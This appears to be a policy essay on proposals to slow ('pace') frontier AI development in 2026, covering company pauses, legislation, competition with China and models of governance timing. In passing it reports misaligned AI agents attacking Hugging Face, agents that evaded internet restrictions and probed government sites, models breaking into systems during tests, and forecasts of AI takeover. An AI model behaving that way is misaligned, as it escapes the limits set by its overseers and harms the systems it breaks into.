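### From a request for a brake to a call to use it

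The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026 with the signatures of 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatures later passed 1,300. The letter asks the US government to support international work on technical and governance "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The full text, reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, says that society may need "the option to buy time" and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

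The letter calls for a working way to slow AI development but leaves open when to use it. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, the letter does not call for a slowdown yet. Someone who wanted development to continue at full speed in 2026 could therefore sign it.

In a 3 September statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed pacing framework.

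Nine days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in capabilities now. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents (agents whose goals differ from what people intended) might do once they were more capable. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

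- Each company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that others can verify what it promises.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Developers would use the time to work on alignment, study what happens inside models and run tests, and the public would have longer to debate. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

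On 30 November Amodei proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release if they judged the risks unacceptable. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors, and could not pass certain capability thresholds until their safeguards had improved to match. But he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

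### How rivals and governments responded

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told reporters in July that his company helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He backed the September essay and matched Amodei's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis also supported the plan. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not, and seems to think each company can be careful on its own. ETV Bharat reported in September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own delay of a model over safety and security concerns.

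*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". He has also argued for lighter rules because of the risk that China will catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His administration has nevertheless held back particular models. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials' concerns delayed the full rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). The new Democratic majorities in Congress could pass a law like the one Amodei has proposed, but Trump could veto it.

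Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times read the September essay as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of global AI governance, which is a poor start for the third step.

### The pauses of 2026

Both leading companies stopped some of their work during the year. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and the Associated Press and Press Trust of India reported the one in September. Anthropic described its summer pauses in a post on 31 August.

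| Company | What it stopped | Length | Background | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to prepare its latest models for release | two weeks, announced 18 August | the Hugging Face attack | ended |
| OpenAI | its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | until 28 August | the same attack | restarted |
| OpenAI | other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | no end date given in September | agents that evaded internet restrictions or probed government sites | OpenAI said it would resume once confident of added safeguards |
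| Anthropic | outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | several weeks for the training environments | break-ins by its models during tests | reported on 31 August |
| Anthropic | pretraining (the first main stage of training) of its next model | at least six weeks, from November to January | no incident, according to Amodei | under way on 30 November; Anthropic may extend it |
| Anthropic | general release of new frontier models | not stated | safeguards lagging behind development | in place on 30 November |

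After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using it in research on better ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Six weeks is very little time for a government. It is about a sixth of the time a top-secret clearance took in late 2024, a twentieth of the average trade negotiation, and 3% of the four years Guest allowed for an agreement on AI training. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, six weeks covers about a third of a doubling.

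The companies had a use for the time too, which was safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, has built restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models, and has fixed over 18,000 security flaws. Weeks are enough for such work because a single company can order it and carry it out.

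### Why one company's pause gains so little

A pause by one company delays the first dangerous system only if that company would have built it. Suppose Anthropic would reach some dangerous capability a month before OpenAI. If Anthropic pauses for six weeks, OpenAI gets there first, and the world gains one month. If OpenAI was already ahead, Anthropic's pause gains no time.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) extends the problem to investors and governments. A company can slow only its own work, so one that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making anyone safer. Investors have funded rapid development. The paper cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with multi-year commitments. Governments can regulate only within their own borders,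 and each fears falling behind. As a result, companies, investors and governments all move faster than any of them considers wise.

The argument is too strong if it means companies cannot slow down at all. Anthropic was already holding back its next model when its shares began trading on 19 November. But that six-week delay is no evidence that shareholders would tolerate a twelve-month one.

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask each company to name the person who can stop a system, and to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long to check it. They do not ask anyone to slow down, but comparing the two times would show whether a slowdown is needed. If a developer builds a model every eight weeks and needs twelve weeks to check each one, its backlog of unchecked models grows by one every 24 weeks.

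AI companies could agree to slow development together, but such an agreement among competitors may break antitrust law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts rules that only rich, established companies could afford to follow. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and objects to the industry policing itself.

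These are good reasons to prefer a law to a private agreement, but passing a law takes time, so the governance lag remains. Amodei accepts this and wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, with evaluators to check them. Six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that the companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property.

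### What an extra year or two could complete

The next table applies the durations from earlier cases to work that begins on the first day of a slowdown.

| Work begun at once | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, at 10 hires a month with 2% monthly departures, 8 months for clearance and 3 for training | about 10 at work | about 115 at work |
| Monitoring equipment for data centres | ready on Plan A's lower estimate | ready on its higher estimate, but not installed |
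| A duty to report accidents, at the pace of the 1986 nuclear convention | in force | in force, with a year of practice |
| A treaty that reuses familiar inspection methods, at the pace of New START | text agreed | in force |
| A limit on training runs, on Guest's central estimate | a quarter of the way to signature | halfway to signature |

A second year of slowdown would help staffing much more than the first, because the first hires don't finish clearance and training until month 11. Two years would still be too short to negotiate the agreement Guest had in mind, unless the talks took no longer than the low end of his range. A two-year slowdown could therefore leave governments with inspectors and equipment but no treaty to enforce.

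None of this happens if nobody starts. Suppose a danger would arrive in D months, a slowdown adds x months, and a response needs R months of work that begins after a wait of s months. The response is in time if

D + x ≥ s + R.

Take an invented danger 36 months away and the hypothetical response that early preparation had cut to 42 months.

| Months gained by slowing | Work starts at once | Work starts 12 months later | Work starts 24 months later |
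|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months late | 18 months late | 30 months late |
| 12 | 6 months early | 6 months late | 18 months late |
| 24 | 18 months early | 6 months early | 6 months late |

If officials put off the work for as long as the slowdown lasts, they finish six months late, as they would have without the slowdown. Without early preparation, the same response takes 72 months and would be a year late even with 24 extra months.

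Amodei's waiting period gives an idea of how strict a restriction would have to be to gain this much time. Suppose developers need 90 days for each generation of models and cannot begin the next until they are allowed to use the last. The AI Futures Project's 18-month progression from automated engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists would then take just under 21 months with Anthropic's 14-day wait. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, it would take 30 to 36 months, and the added 12 to 18 months is close to his extra year or two. These are upper limits, since researchers would keep working with older models during the wait.

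### A rival gains ground

Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. If Chinese developers kept their pace and needed nothing from American ones, a slowdown that set the United States back a year would erase a twelve-month lead and turn a six-month lead into a six-month deficit. Chinese companies do learn from American models, so they would slow down somewhat too. Gan estimates, on uncertain assumptions, that a leader could halt for about a year before losing first place. A two-year delay would lose the lead on any of these figures.

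Amodei would first lengthen the lead. He would block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres, and protect model weights and algorithmic secrets. He also wants stronger measures against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. In Gan's model, the follower takes longer to catch up if either its own research or its copying is weakened. But the same measures give Beijing a reason to see a slowdown as a trap, and if China doesn't join, a slowdown can last only as long as the lead.

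Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions how much a country would lose by giving up its lead in AI. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in frontier models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. This is a fair challenge to vague talk of winning the race, but it will not reassure a government that sees even a small chance of a decisive Chinese advantage.

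### Benefits arrive later

If AI development slows, people will die of diseases that faster progress might have cured. Amodei takes this seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a one-year delay would lead to a great many deaths.

The reply is that a catastrophe would cost far more. Suppose it would destroy the equivalent of Y years of AI's benefits. A delay of x years is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

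x/Y.

With an invented Y of 50, a one-year delay must lower the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points to be worthwhile. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research multiplies the danger at every later stage by 0.36, which would cut a 75% chance of catastrophe to about 40%. He chose the 0.36 figure to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project, so it is not independent evidence, but even a tenth of the effect would exceed the two-point threshold. If developers spent the year badly, the chance would hardly fall and the delay would be a net loss.

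A slowdown also would not necessarily delay every benefit. IFP proposes reallocating staff and chips, partly to new applications, which could bring some benefits sooner. Cures that depend on more capable models would come later, though IFP thinks frontier AI might still advance much faster than it does today, even under a slowdown.

### Computing power accumulates

Companies keep installing chips while they hold back research, so progress is faster when they resume. By Gan's equations, in which research capacity keeps doubling every year, developers who pause for p months at the start of the 18-month climb reach the top in month T, where

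2^(T/12) = 2^(p/12) + 2^1.5 − 1.

A 12-month pause moves the end of the climb from month 18 to month 23.2, a gain of only about five months. A 24-month pause gains 12.5 months. Developers would therefore have to stop for almost two years to delay the most capable systems by Amodei's extra year. The first advances after the restart are delayed by the full length of the pause, but the later and more dangerous ones follow in quick succession.

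Governments could limit the number of chips as well as their use, as one variant of Plan A would. If research capacity stayed constant during a 12-month pause, the pause would gain the whole 12 months. But a limit on the number of chips is much harder to ask of companies that have already signed contracts for new data centres. IFP's reallocation avoids wasting the chips, but their owners could switch them back to research as soon as the rule lapsed.

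### A pause that never ends, or ends too soon

A temporary restriction can outlast its purpose. Nobody can prove that a future AI system is safe, so opponents of the technology could always ask for another test, and regulators have more to fear from approving a disastrous system than from delaying a beneficial one. Some politicians openly want a permanent rule. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Casar thinks slowing down is not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

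Legislators can give a slowdown an expiry date, so that its supporters have to win a new vote to keep it. Congress made most of the expiring powers in the PATRIOT Act permanent, however, so an expiry date gives limited protection against indefinite extension. Companies also know exactly how long they have to hold out. Ending the slowdown only when institutions meet stated conditions avoids that problem, but then anyone who wants the slowdown to continue has a reason to obstruct those institutions.

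Collapse may be the more likely failure, since a single important company or government can cause it by leaving. If the chance of such an exit were 3% each month, a 24-month slowdown would have a 48% chance of lasting its full term and would last about 17 months on average. After a collapse, companies would race with all the chips they had accumulated.

Trained inspectors and tested equipment would also remain after a slowdown collapsed. Governments that did the most useful work in the first months would therefore gain something even if the slowdown failed early. They should start hiring inspectors especially quickly, because no new recruit would have finished clearance and training if the slowdown ended after ten months.

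## Is time or political will the constraint?

Faster procedures will not make a government limit AI if it does not want to. If unwillingness is the main obstacle, the months that preparation could save are worth little. Other critics accept that governments are slow but doubt that this does much harm, either because AI also changes society slowly or because slow procedures produce better rules.

### Governments that do not want an agreement

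Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the conditions for preventive governance of AI may never exist. He uses the term to mean treaties, institutions or conditional promises that governments create before anyone deploys very powerful AI. He thinks researchers mistake the lack of such governance for a coordination problem that a clever enough design could solve, when the main governments have no reason to want any design.

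The United States builds most frontier models and controls much of the supply of chips. If Americans wanted different rules for AI, Congress or the states could pass them without foreign approval. The US government wants manufacturing, military bases and help with export controls from its allies, but it does not want them to regulate AI. Smaller countries have little to bargain with, and their governments know less about the technology than the US and Chinese governments they would like to constrain. Inspection would also be difficult because the United States and China increasingly guard their best models as strategic secrets.

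Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht's evidence is the muted response to the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. If governments had understood the stakes, he argues, India would have objected to being put in the middle group and the EU would have protested that its members were split between groups. But Biden was about to leave office, and some governments may have stayed quiet because they expected his successor to drop the rule.

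Leicht's historical model is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval arms race continued after the First World War despite its ruinous expense, and stopped only once Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. The treaty entered into force 57 months after the armistice. The conference opened after 36 months and lasted 3, and ratification took another 18. The wait for willing governments was the longest stage, but negotiation and ratification still took more than a third of the time.

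Chesterman (2026) takes a similar view of institutions in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, arguing that major change in the global order requires a crisis. He allows for swift exceptions such as the Montreal Protocol. Governments agreed on that treaty in September 1987, 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole and without a disaster. American producers were already working on substitutes for the chemicals it restricted, which fits Leicht's emphasis on incentives.

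Leicht expects agreements on AI to be reactive. After a crisis such as a wave of cyberattacks or the spread of a dangerous model to rogue groups, leaders would agree on something narrow at a late-night summit, advised by whoever was available. He cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as the best precedent, because it dealt with one risk from one country and had Chinese and Russian support. He also warns that the Treaty of Versailles came out of similar conditions, with experts sidelined and leaders responding to public anger. He therefore wants short proposals ready in advance, in parts that a tired minister could adopt separately.

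### How slowly AI changes society

If AI takes decades to transform society, a treaty that takes four years may be quick enough. Princeton's Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, so its effects could still be large. Companies have to turn a new capability into products, and their customers have to reorganise work around them. Narayanan told Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that he expects this to take "decades, not months or years".

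Adoption figures from 2026 mostly support him. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it quadrupled over the same period. McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

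In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) qualified the thesis, saying it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that build better ones still. He does not think this has begun. In September, he argued that handing tasks to AI does not automate a whole process, and that automating a process does not guarantee faster progress. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they ship only moderately faster.

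Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* gives a different kind of slower forecast. It estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If each unit of progress causes r further units, the total is 1 + r + r² + …, which is finite and equal to 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1. A loop 5 to 10 times too weak has an r of 0.1 to 0.2, so it would increase progress by only 11 to 25%.

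The evidence from November suggests a stronger loop. If feedback alone explained the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, r would be about 0.47, well above Naam's range but still less than half of what a self-sustaining loop needs. The comparison is rough because METR studied well-specified tasks at one company. Sceptics quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, point out that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' abilities.

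Some forecasters changed their minds anyway. Patel (2026) had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* now expects it by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. A forecast that can shift by years in three months is weak evidence about dates, but it is a reason not to plan only around the slow forecast.

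Whichever side of this dispute is right, slow adoption gives legislators time to deal with jobs, schools and professional standards. It gives them much less time to deal with misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept in their May 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not have to wait either, and did so while OpenAI was still testing them.

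To limit misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend strengthening defences rather than trying to keep dangerous capabilities scarce. They argue that rivals can match frontier models within months, so restrictions delay the spread of these capabilities by a few months at most and need ever more control to maintain. But defences also take time to build, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. Narayanan also says fully closed-loop self-improvement is a better target for regulation than computing thresholds. The governance lag applies to this proposal too, because a government would need a working rule before the loop closed.

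### What slow procedure is good for

Slow procedures give officials time to gather evidence and the people affected time to object. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore count bypassing them as one of three features that make an intervention "extraordinary". The other two are restricting people who did not cause the harm and acting before anyone has demonstrated harm. They argue that a measure with more of these features should have a stronger justification.

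The US Communications Decency Act shows what can go wrong when lawmakers act in haste. The act made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors over the internet. Congress had held long hearings on the telecommunications law that contained it, but added the decency provisions after the hearings or during floor debate. President Clinton signed the law in February 1996, and in June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the act's main restrictions as too vague and too broad. The act also contains a section that shields websites from liability for what their users post, which is still in force thirty years later. A hurried rule can therefore last, and may then cause more problems than one that fails.

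Courts can take decades to correct a broad law. Chesterman notes that the American computer crime law of 1984, read literally, exposed people to prison for sharing a password with their spouse. The Supreme Court did not narrow the law substantially until 2021.

UNU's *Why AI Governance is a Marathon* reports a more general defence of patience by Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He points out that the legal and corporate systems that followed the Industrial Revolution took decades to stabilise, and thinks endurance and coordination matter more than speed. The same history also shows that delay can harm people. Britain passed its first factory law in 1802 but had no professional inspectors to enforce such laws until 1833, and children worked in the mills throughout.

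The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A Dutch study, cited by the European Environment Agency in 2001, estimated that a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 victims. By 1965 researchers had good reason to suspect that asbestos caused a rare cancer, but they had not proved it. Chesterman's example of harmful delay is the two decades in which governments did little about social media. That delay may prove as serious, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media causes.

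These cases suggest judging a delay by what people do with it. Hearings on the decency provisions might have exposed their vagueness within weeks. The Dutch waited 28 years, and most of that time added little that would have changed the decision.

Waiting can also make good rules harder to write. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht argues that detailed rules for superintelligence will address the wrong problems if officials write them before human-level AI is widely used. But by then, mass unemployment or a new arms race may have left politicians unable to make careful decisions. He would use the calmer years before then to strengthen governments' ability to understand AI, which is useful whatever rules they adopt.

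### How will and time affect each other

Leicht is the leading advocate of the view that political will is the constraint, yet he calls the slowness of treaties an "even larger" obstacle than disagreement about AI's importance. Governments keep discovering that AI matters more than they thought. Each discovery can reopen what negotiators had settled, and longer talks leave more time for this to happen. His example is the EU AI Act, which began as a technical matter for officials. When AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over, saw little reason to trust compromises that others had made with different priorities, and nearly let the law fail.

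A simple model shows how the two constraints interact. Let q be the chance that an incident makes the necessary governments willing to act, R the months the procedure takes, and h the half-life of their willingness, the time after which half of such openings have closed. The chance of an agreement is

q × 2^(−R/h).

The table uses an invented half-life of 12 months.

| Length of procedure | Chance that willingness lasts | Chance of agreement if q = 20% | Chance of agreement if q = 40% |
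|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 75% | 15% | 30% |
| 24 months | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| 48 months | 6% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

Part of Leicht's objection is sound, because no procedure is fast enough if q is zero. If q is above zero, doubling it doubles the chance of agreement. Halving the length of the procedure multiplies that chance by 2^(R/2h), which is more than 2 whenever R is more than twice h. In this example, halving the length of a four-year negotiation quadruples the chance of success. Halving a five-month negotiation raises it by only about a sixth, so campaigners would do better to work on persuasion.

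Nobody has measured the half-life for AI, and willingness can grow during talks as well as fade. R also depends on how willing governments are. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* recounts that Trump's June order on early testing came within about two months of Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from wide release. It also reports that export controls followed when the company released a scaled-back version. A worried administration acted within weeks because it chose measures that needed no one else's consent. Such measures are also easy to undo, and Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that officials often partly reverse them but usually leave something in place.

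When action requires others' consent, procedure also determines how much political will is enough. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites a similar result and explains why such opinion may not produce a law. From January 2027, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

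| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 senators | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 senators | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 representatives | up to 40 |

Wiblin thinks 60 senators would probably support some AI bill, but that it would be hard to get the 67 needed to override a veto without weakening the bill. Whether the obstacle is a lack of will in Congress or the veto is partly a matter of wording, since 60 votes would be enough under a different procedure. He suggests starting with measures that might attract 70 or more senators, such as requiring companies to protect their model weights from Chinese theft.

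Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, blames slow procedure, but some of her examples point to a lack of political will. She notes that Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. A faster legislature would not change his mind, although it could act sooner under a president who disagreed with him.

Politicians' willingness to act also depends on the timing of elections. In August 2026, Leicht told Schneider in *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* that many politicians were avoiding the subject until they saw the midterm results, and would enter 2027 convinced that they had to do something. By November, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026), he expected an attempt to control the speed of AI development in the near future, and warned that politicians would choose a flawed method if nobody had prepared a better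 one. He can expect this while doubting treaties because the United States could try it alone. His warning implies that preparation time is valuable even on his view.

### What each view predicts after a severe incident

The rival explanations predict different things about the months after an AI disaster.

| View | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Will is the constraint | leaders agree quickly on something narrow if their interests align, and on nothing otherwise | willing governments that still take years over a simple measure |
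| Time is the constraint | leaders may agree early, but a working arrangement follows much later | a demanding agreement that works within months |
| AI is a normal technology | ordinary laws and better defences cope, though governments that neglected defences turn to restrictions | harm that spreads faster than ordinary policy can respond |
| Slow procedure does useful work | governments soon revise or abandon hurried rules | hurried rules that last and work well |

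The year 2026 is a weak test of these predictions because no incident was as severe as they require. The attack on Hugging Face was alarming, but it killed nobody and disabled no essential service.

The agreement on a US–China alert channel fits Leicht's prediction best. It was narrow and quick, and the leaders and their close advisers arranged it. Leicht had argued in his essay that even such a limited agreement would require the two governments' interests to align suddenly, and they did because both feared misreading an accident.

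On 16 November, 52 days after the announcement, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the mechanism was not yet operational and that communication still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials. This delay seems to be only weak evidence that time is the constraint, because the hotline between Washington and Moscow took 71 days to open after the two governments signed the agreement in June 1963, and that is not generally regarded as a failure of will or procedure.

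Trump's statements in the days around the Shenzhen summit were mixed. On 19 November he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after the summit he said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The administration seems willing to accept small measures but not large ones, which is roughly what Leicht would expect.

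The White House's measures on particular models partly support Narayanan and Kapoor's warning in May that governments that did not invest in defences would be forced to impose more onerous restrictions. The suspension of Anthropic's models lasted only weeks, which also supports the case for slow procedure. But the hurried testing order was still in place in the autumn.

An alert channel is a better test of whether time or political will is the constraint, and that test was already under way at the end of the year. The channel needs only a definition of an incident and an office at each end, with no ratification, inspectors or new technology. The Straits Times reported that Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If the channel is still not working by the middle of 2027, lack of time is unlikely to be the reason.
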